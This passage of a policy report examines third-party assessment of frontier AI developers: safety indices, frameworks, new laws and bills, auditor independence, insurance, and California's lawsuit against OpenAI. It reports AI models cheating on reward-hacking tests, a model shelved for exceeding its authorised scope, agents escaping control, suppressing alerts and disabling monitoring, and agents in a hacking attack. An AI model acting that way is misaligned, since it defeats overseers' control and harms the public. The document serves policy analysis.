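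The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covers finished fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If they are right, the index works like the pass/fail certificates in the economic models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes differences in disclosure mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

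### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practice more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collects public documents, news reports and test results, and sends each company a questionnaire. It gives this evidence to a panel of outside experts (seven in 2026). Each expert assigns letter grades in the domains they know best and decides how to weight the indicators. The institute averages the grades within each of six domains, then averages the domains.

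| Developer | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
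| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

IEEE Spectrum's article on the first edition, *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". The leading companies' grades rose over the next year and then stopped rising.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because 35 of the 37 indicators in the summer 2026 edition came from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and six reviewers served on both panels. Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in 2026, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The two new indicators, on harmful incidents and military use, may have contributed to the drop.

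Small changes in the scores mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, though the text of the report still gives it a C+. If one of five reviewers grading a domain lowers a company from B to C, the domain score falls by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03. One reviewer's change of mind could therefore explain OpenAI's lower grade, but not the falls of more than 0.5 at xAI and DeepSeek.

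Despite having more assessors, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in risk assessment, the domain where outside testing counts most. Reviewers praised OpenAI for working with a variety of outside testers, but found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations and that none had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

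### Ratings of safety frameworks

Researchers also rate developers' safety frameworks. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed grading frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, with 21 indicators. One of their stated aims was to promote a race to the top. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by then, and another 13 companies had said they would do so by February 2025.

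By December 2025, twelve developers had frontier safety frameworks. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, scores these frameworks against existing practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes its method, which uses 65 weighted criteria. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four headings (how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process), but its own panel assigns the grades.

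These ratings are based on published text, so they measure what a developer has promised, not whether it keeps the promise. They can also be slow to reflect a weakened promise. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B− between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, although the company dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards during the same period. One reviewer wrote that this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed in the industry.

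### Do the scores reward publication?

Critics can make a strong case that indices reward companies for publishing documents rather than for being safe. In the transparency index, a developer earns the point for reporting a risk evaluation whether the results are good or bad. IBM scored 95 for Granite, a family of small models that nobody regards as close to the frontier, and put the cost of one version at about $10 million. A developer that had excellent security but disclosed nothing would score badly.

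Companies can also raise their scores by answering questionnaires. In 2026, Meta completed the Future of Life Institute's survey for the AI Safety Index for the first time, and its grade for information sharing rose from D− to D+. xAI stopped completing the survey, and its grade fell from C to D. Completing the survey is one of the ten indicators in that domain. Another is whether the company endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can score lower for disagreeing with the institute. Neither indicator explains the whole change at xAI, whose chatbot had meanwhile produced sexual images of real people, including minors.

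The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or discloses little, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that it cannot grade the protection of model weights because companies rarely describe it. It says it chose indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. It has also added the record of harmful incidents, which a company cannot improve by writing a policy. Wan and colleagues claim less for their index, treating transparency as a means to goals such as accountability and informed policy. They have also stopped giving points for uninformative statements.

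These answers justify publishing the scores, but not treating a high score as evidence that a company is safe. Anthropic had the best overall grade, yet METR found that its public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. This shows how far a public document can differ from the private record. The indices are more informative when they show that a company has deleted a disclosure or weakened a pledge, because anyone can check that.

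Scores of how individual models behave can show differences that a single grade for a company would conceal. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a tracker in late 2026 that runs 17 tests on many developers' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases on a test of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well), compared with 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models came first on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents.

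Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will push developers to compete on safety. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Gray Swan developed some of its newest tests with Nvidia, whose models are also in the rankings. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The tracker is too new to show a trend, and developers may learn to pass its tests, as hospitals learned to improve their published death rates. But developers themselves rarely report how frontier models perform on standard tests of responsible behaviour, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

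### What prompted the changes

Scores can show that practice changed but not why. For some changes, the developer or a reporter has named a trigger.

| Change | Direction | Reported trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve developers had safety frameworks by December 2025, up from a few in September 2024 | Gain | Governments: companies made the pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 |
| OpenAI repaired two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Gain | An outside finding, by the US government's CAISI |
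| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause (February 2026) | Retreat | Competition from rivals |
| Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to new models (June 2026) | Gain | The US government, over the models' hacking ability |
| OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors (September 2026) | Gain | A rival's move: Anthropic had made the same pledge that day |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Gain | Internal safety tests |

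Governments prompted the broadest changes. The Seoul pledges produced most of the frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller 2026 versions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework after the EU's code of practice listed it as a serious risk. Wan and colleagues present this as a sign of the code's influence and disclose that one of them helped write the code.

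The restrictions of June 2026 were even less voluntary. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which gave officials time to assess what the model could do. The assessment delayed the wider release, but the government had the power to insist on it.

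Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would have paused regardless of what other companies did. Under its February 2026 policy, it need not pause unless it has a significant lead. Semafor reported at the time that the company made the change to avoid slowing its development. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it.

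A serious argument for conditional pledges is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to a less careful one. But if every company will hold back only when its rivals do, the least cautious company sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded assessors required little sacrifice at the time, while honouring a pause could have made a company lose its position in the market. Competition may therefore improve commitments that are easy to keep while weakening those that could harm a company's business.

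Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the gain that cost a company the most. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had abandoned a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is close to what a race to the top should produce, since a developer gave up a release over a safety finding, but OpenAI made the finding itself. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. Zvi Mowshowitz describes that model in *AI #197* as the latest frontier model.

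The outside findings in the table led to a specific repair, not a general change in policy. These six cases are not enough to conclude that assessment has no broader effect, because they include only changes that somebody announced or leaked, and a developer may prefer to credit its own tests over an outsider's.

Possible causes of a change in safety practice also often occur close together. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 internally soon after both the Hugging Face attack and METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitors. Either event might have made OpenAI's staff more careful, and nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. Models were also becoming more dangerous, which gives developers a reason to test more and outsiders a reason to pay attention, even if neither group influences the other.

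Comparing developers doesn't settle whether outside assessment improves safety practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind receive a great deal of outside assessment and have the highest grades, but outside assessment counts toward the grades, and companies that already care about safety are more likely to invite assessors in. A fairer comparison would need similar developers to come under scrutiny at different times. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a White House task force gave all frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

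### Do customers, investors or staff react?

Neither index tracks whether customers, investors or employees respond to its scores, and direct evidence that they do is very thin.

The most encouraging evidence is that, in the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses want to know about a model's training data and safeguards because they take on some of its risks when they build products on it. IBM advertises its Granite models on these grounds.

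This explanation is plausible but untested. It rests on four companies, one of which, Amazon, scored only 39. Another company declined to take part, saying this type of transparency was not appropriate for businesses that sell to enterprises. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not the developers whose models raise the most serious concerns. If safety-minded customers were shifting the market for frontier models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should be competing for the top places, but they are not.

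Few companies would stay silent if silence hurt them as much as it does in Milgrom's model. Yet ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted in 2025, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, neither filed a report nor received a score. One of the ten explained that its team was too busy, but large companies would find time to report if their customers insisted on it.

In the clearest reaction by a customer, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon was responding to those limits, not to an assessor's report, but the case shows that an important buyer may penalise a developer for caution. Courts have also penalised developers. The Future of Life Institute notes a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety, which arose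 from alleged harm and not from an assessor's grade.

Journalists pass the grades on to buyers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for people who buy business technology, told readers that the results raised questions about suppliers' governance, but warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. To find out whether such coverage influences buyers, a researcher could ask companies that recently chose a model whether they had seen the grades, or compare new contracts before and after an edition appeared. Share prices would help little, because Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses and several other developers have never sold shares to the public.

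### What experts recommend

Experts strongly favour third-party assessment. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists in companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that companies should commission third-party audits of their models. Only a few other measures, including risk assessment before release and tests for dangerous capabilities, drew as much agreement.

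The experts' support for audits is less impressive given that they approved of nearly everything in the survey. On average, about 85 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement. They could also agree that companies "should" do something without having to choose between, say, an audit and better security for the same money.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to judge how well each of 27 measures would reduce particular risks, and then to choose the combination they preferred. The experts came from several fields, including critical infrastructure, discrimination, and chemical and biological weapons. Third-party audits before release, risk assessments and the sharing of information about incidents stood out. More than 60 per cent of the experts thought these three measures effective in each of the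 four areas of risk, and more than 40 per cent included them in their preferred combination.

The agreement across fields gives the recommendations some weight, since an expert on power grids has no obvious reason to share the views of AI safety researchers. But both surveys record what people expected before anyone had much experience of auditing frontier developers. Those expectations are a good reason to try a measure, but they are not evidence that it works. Respondents could not judge from experience whether audits still work when the developer chooses the auditor and edits the report. The surveys are also not fully independent of the rest of the literature. Noemi Dreksler worked on both surveys and on the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, and Rishi Bommasani worked on the second survey, the transparency index and the California report.

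## Laws, funding and the supervision of assessors

Between July 2025 and December 2026, the European Union, two American states, members of Congress and the White House produced schemes that limit some choices developers make about outside assessment, such as whom to invite and what to publish. None includes the central feature of the Gujarat reform, which was that someone other than the audited company chose the auditor.

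### The schemes and their terms

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model that poses "systemic risk", a category that includes frontier models. A developer may skip this step if a comparable model has already proved acceptably safe, or if it searched early for a suitable assessor and found none. The AI Act itself is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

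Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From January 2028, every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose how they manage risk but not to have an outsider check. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

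California passed two laws about assessors in September 2026. The first requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), but no developer has to hire one (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The second sets up a register of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

The most detailed scheme is still a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require a yearly audit of "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need continuous assessment by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest action.

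The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September. The one-page text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. The White House later gave all frontier developers until the end of December to hire outside auditors.

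| | EU code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be assessed? | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Nobody | Large developers yearly; very large ones continuously as well | The six signatories, by their own promise |
| Against whose standard? | The code's, though developers set their own risk limits | The Act's, chiefly that the developer follows its own framework | Standards that the state will identify by 2028 | The developer's framework, above a federal minimum; for very large developers, also a federal test of acceptable risk | Each company's own controls |
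| Who picks the assessor? | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer; very large ones must pick a licensed IVO | The company |
| Who pays? | Not fixed | The developer may, but not according to the result | The developer may, at market rates and not according to the result | The developer may pay its yearly auditor, but not according to the result; regulators would write the rules for IVOs | Not fixed |
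| What is published? | Summaries, where these help to manage the risk; fuller reports go to the EU's AI Office | A summary and a redacted report | IVOs report each year on their methods and funding | Summaries and redacted reports | Nothing required |
| What follows a bad result? | The developer reconsiders whether the risk is acceptable; the Commission can demand changes or restrict the model | Publication, and fines for breaking the Act | A court may take the audit into account | The developer must respond in writing; the Commerce Secretary can halt a model if catastrophe is imminent | The company promises to fix the problem |

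The FRONTIER Act would do the most to stop a developer from hiding a bad result. At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The IVO would have to describe any limits on its access, and officials could challenge redactions. Under the engrossed text of SB 315 (a version approved before final passage), the auditor reports to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. State officials are entitled only to that redacted copy.

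Neither text forces a developer to take an assessor's advice. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 14 days to tell its IVO how it plans to respond, and the IVO would then say whether it considers the plan adequate. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but not for rejecting a recommendation. Regulators could write rules requiring corrective action in some circumstances. Otherwise, the main remedy is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

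The bill would also override state rules, whether stronger or weaker. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the laws the bill aims to override. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, Illinois may lose its audit requirement before any developer has to comply with it. Overriding state law has already proved contentious. A bipartisan federal bill published in June combined twice-yearly audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

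### Auditing promises or auditing safety

Suppose one developer's framework promises a human uplift study before every release, and the developer runs one for five of six releases. A rival promises only to "consider expert input where appropriate" and has one informal conversation with an expert. An auditor who compares each company with its own framework must report a serious deviation at the first and none at the second, although the first did far more to find out whether its models were dangerous.

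SB 315 reduces this problem a little by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover, including security and the risks of using models internally, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic had been subject to such audits when it dropped its promise to pause, the next audit would have tested it against the new, weaker promise.

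Auditing developers against their own promises can keep safety practice from improving. Once a broken promise can lead to a fine, a careful lawyer will advise the company to promise only what it already does. Still, a large advantage of this approach is that auditors can use it now, before anyone agrees on an outside standard.

An outside standard stops companies from setting their own requirements, but most of the people who know enough to write the standard work in the industry. The Accord's signatories will meet to set standards themselves. Under SB 813, the working groups that advise California must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors can most easily agree on practices that all of them already follow. The EU code has a similar weakness because it exempts models that are as safe as existing ones from outside evaluation, so a developer can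 avoid evaluation by matching past practice.

The FRONTIER Act takes an approach that depends less on current practice. An IVO would judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In its simplest form, the test is:

expected benefit > (probability of catastrophe) × (cost of catastrophe)

If a model's expected benefits were worth $200 billion and a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, the model would pass as long as the probability of catastrophe was below 1 per cent. A model with a probability of 0.9 per cent would pass even if the developer could cut that figure to 0.1 per cent for $10 million, reducing expected harm by $160 billion. The test also allows more risk to people who never use a model if the model is more profitable or useful. No assessor can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster to within a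 fraction of a per cent, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite verdicts.

A better test would be whether the developer has left out any safeguard that would reduce expected harm by more than it costs. It would become stricter as safeguards got cheaper. The bill already has some protection against outdated methods, because officials would review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year and could revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete.

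### Licensed private regulators

The FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs resemble the private regulators that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government sets a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators. Each regulator develops its own rules and methods of checking, and every developer must buy the services of one of them. The government measures whether the companies under each regulator achieve the required result, and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose companies do not.

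A private regulator of this kind has more power than an auditor, because it writes detailed rules that the companies it regulates must obey. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would choose its own benchmarks and methods, but could only recommend changes. It would also have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Hadfield and Clark argue mainly that governments lack the expertise, and often the speed, to write technical rules for AI. Private regulators could pay higher salaries and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Competing for clients would also give them a reason to find cheaper ways to meet the government's target. Fathom makes the same case for the FRONTIER Act, arguing that perfect rules frozen in place "won't work".

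Competition for clients may also lead private regulators to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That could work for self-driving cars, where officials can compare regulators by counting crashes per million miles. It would work much less well for frontier AI, because a lenient regulator and a strict one may both go ten years without a catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would instead have to judge whether the models an IVO had verified reached acceptable levels of risk, which requires much of the expertise that the government was assumed to lack.

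Because there are few frontier developers, they are more likely to capture the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that assess them. If three IVOs shared five very large clients, losing one client could cost an IVO half its income. Officials might also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if only two others would remain. Audit regulators have faced this difficulty since Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent of the industry.

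The other main objection concerns liability protection. SB 813 as introduced would have let private organisations certify AI systems, and certification could have protected developers in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A developer could then have chosen and paid an assessor and received protection from lawsuits by people its model harmed. The final law has no such protection. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a jury can consider that the audit took place and how thorough it was. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including frontier developers.

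The FRONTIER Act protects the assessor instead. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The victim would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Even an IVO that had knowingly ignored a flaw could not be held liable for a resulting cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody.

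There is a reasonable argument for some protection from liability, because a firm that earns a few million dollars a year could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and might refuse the work or fail to find insurance. But an assessor has less to fear from a careless report if almost nobody can sue it and it cannot lose its licence until officials notice a problem. Congress could cap an IVO's liability at several times its fees, which would still penalise negligence without making bankruptcy certain.

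### Who pays the assessors

METR's largest announced donation, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to fund ambitious charities. METR relies on donors instead of developers, which protects it from the simplest conflict of interest, but it must keep those donors satisfied. Some donors also have interests in the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is among the largest funders of AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic.

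Commercial assessors can grow faster than charities. In 2025 Irregular, which had tested GPT-5's hacking ability, raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. It can use that money to hire specialists who might never work for a charity. But investors expect a return, and an assessor's obvious customers are the developers whose models it assesses.

The best argument for letting developers pay is that assessment has to be funded and they can afford it. If continuous assessment cost $5 million a year for each of five very large developers, the total would be $25 million a year, more than METR's entire grant. Donors who covered this cost would be subsidizing some of the richest companies in the world. When developers pay, charitable money is also left for research that no company wants to fund.

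The usual safeguard is to forbid fees that depend on the verdict, as SB 315 and SB 813 both do. This does not settle who gets next year's contract. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer, which normally renews the contract nine times out of ten. The auditor can then expect nine further years of work on average, worth $1.8 million in profit. If a harsh report would end the relationship, the auditor would lose that expected profit by writing one, even though its fee for the report is the same whatever the verdict.

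A long, fixed appointment that the developer cannot cancel would remove most of this pressure until the term was nearly over. A pooled fund would remove more of it. Every developer would pay a levy, and an independent body would choose and pay the assessors. The FRONTIER Act already provides for a fee on large developers to cover the cost of registering them, so Congress could collect a larger one in the same way. The body running the fund would need to check assessors' work, as the Gujarat reform did, and resist lobbying by developers.

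### Shares and job offers

SB 315 bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for yearly audits. Anthropic took part in a $50 million funding round in 2025 for Goodfire, one of the four organisations now working inside OpenAI. The Illinois law would therefore bar Anthropic from hiring Goodfire as its auditor while it kept that stake. The law would still let OpenAI hire Goodfire, even though a rival would then own part of OpenAI's auditor.

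Indirect ties are harder to detect. Sequoia has invested in both Irregular and OpenAI, so a damaging finding by Irregular about OpenAI could reduce the value of Sequoia's stake in OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this has influenced Irregular's work. Readers can consider the possibility only if the assessor discloses its investors, because a list of the assessor's own shareholdings would not reveal the connection.

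People also move between developers and assessors. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Their experience is much of what makes them useful, because someone who has trained frontier models knows where problems are likely to be. But former employees of private companies may still hold shares that they cannot easily sell, and an assessor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR recognised this when it had a colleague review the work of someone with an offer from Anthropic.

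Accounting has rules for most of these situations. Auditors in the United States may not own shares in a client they audit, and a company generally must wait a year before putting a former member of its audit team in charge of its finances. AI assessors could adopt a similar waiting period, at least for those who led an assessment. A complete ban on hiring from developers would do more harm than good while so few people have the necessary skills.

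A departing assessor may also take secrets to a new employer. In 2017 the accounting firm KPMG admitted that some of its staff had received confidential lists of the audits that its regulator planned to inspect. Those involved included people KPMG had hired from the regulator, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI assessor who joined a developer might know which unpublished tests the developer's next model would face.

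### Auditing the auditors

KPMG's regulator was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse. Before then, American accountants had largely supervised one another. The PCAOB registers every firm that audits public companies and writes the standards for their audits. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the auditor's working papers and question the staff. The inspectors can find that an auditor signed off on accounts without enough evidence, even if the accounts later turn out to be correct.

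PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. These figures overstate how often auditors fail, because inspectors concentrate on difficult cases. But all of the firms were already registered and qualified, so a licence alone is a weak guarantee of good auditing.

Existing AI schemes contain parts of such a system. AB 1405's register will at least show who claims to be an AI auditor. An earlier version would also have let the public report an auditor's misconduct, and the Senate Committee on Appropriations estimated in *AB 1405* (2025) that this version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. SB 813 goes further and will let California suspend an IVO for a conflict of interest, poor records or a misleading report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order another assessment at any time to reproduce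 an IVO's findings, which is similar to Gujarat's back-checks.

An inspector can check an assessor's work only if the assessor has kept good records. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. SB 315 may make such records hard to keep, because it lets a developer protect its secrets by restricting an auditor's note-taking and forbidding the auditor to copy or remove documents. The developer must keep the auditor's report, but the law does not require anyone to keep the notes and test results behind it. The FRONTIER Act would require both an IVO and its client to keep the supporting materials for at least five years.

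A PCAOB for AI would differ from the original in two ways. Accountants have detailed rules for what a company's accounts must contain, while AI assessors still disagree about how to test for the most serious risks. An inspector could therefore show that an assessor skipped a promised test, but might have no agreed basis for criticising a poorly chosen one. The new body would also draw its staff from the same small group of experts as the assessors and developers. It could begin with tasks that require less agreement, such as checking conflicts of interest, repeating a sample of tests and planting faults for assessors to find.

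Funding for such a body would be easier to arrange. Public companies pay most of the PCAOB's budget through a compulsory fee that rises with their market value, so they cannot withhold money from an inspector they dislike. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the budget and appoints the board.

### Insurance

Without any new regulator, insurers could press developers to become safer by charging them less after a good audit, much as fire insurers once backed Underwriters Laboratories. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose founders include METR's former chief operating officer, Rajiv Dattani, is trying this with AI agents by combining a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. These policies suit common commercial losses, such as those from an agent leaking a customer's data, because insurers can collect enough claims to set a price.

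An insurance discount gives a developer little reason to prevent catastrophes if the losses would far exceed the policy's limit. Suppose that better safety work would halve a developer's annual risk of causing a $10 billion loss, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected loss would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million, so an insurer that covered everything could offer a discount of up to $5 million. But if the policy paid out at most $300 million, the insurer's expected cost would fall by only $150,000, which is less than the lowest cost estimate for even the simplest frontier audit. If the catastrophe happened, the victims would bear most of the loss.

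In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If the law required developers to carry insurance, a developer that could not find cover because of such exclusions would have to become safer or stop operating. Without such a law, developers can operate uninsured.

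The American nuclear industry offers a partial solution. Reactor operators must buy insurance, and after a serious accident at any reactor, all of them must contribute to a shared fund. Each company therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' safety. The industry also has its own assessor, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose plant ratings affect insurance premiums. Frontier AI developers could have a similar arrangement, in which a finding at one company affected the others' finances. The nuclear system works alongside a powerful government regulator, so its record does not show that mutual insurance would be enough on its own.

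### Public procurement

A government can also make assessment a condition of buying from a company. Since 2011, the FedRAMP programme has set security requirements for cloud services that US federal agencies use. Providers have usually had to hire an accredited outside assessor, and large technology companies have accepted this because they want the government as a customer. A similar programme for AI could require a recent audit before an agency buys access to a frontier model. It could start sooner than a law that applied to every developer, and agencies could tighten the requirement with each new contract.

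This would work only if the agencies were willing to go without a popular model. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a government may instead use its contracts to oppose a developer's restrictions. Procurement also has less influence over a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, or whose models the government needs more than the company needs the government's business. And if agencies accepted any audit report, whatever it found, developers would have an incentive to choose a lenient assessor.

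### California's case against OpenAI

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to strangers, which customers and voluntary agreements cannot do. In a suit filed on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

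According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is suing under California's unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements to consumers, and for public nuisance, a claim usually made against activities that endanger a whole community. California wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

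Most of the evidence that press accounts describe came from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as the company's later research on how hard it is to supervise capable models.

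It is unclear whether outside assessments contributed to the complaint. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, a figure that also appeared in METR's August investigation. But the state could have obtained the number from that investigation, from the technical report OpenAI published the same day, or from its subpoena. METR and Redwood had also studied OpenAI's monitors, but accounts of the complaint attribute the evidence about monitoring to OpenAI.

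OpenAI has cited outside assessment in its defence. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company's response to the attack included publishing "detailed technical and independent reports". He also argued that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major developer has. Courts will have to decide how much credit a company deserves for inviting an investigation after harm has occurred. They could reasonably give more credit to a developer that had also acted on an assessor's earlier warning.

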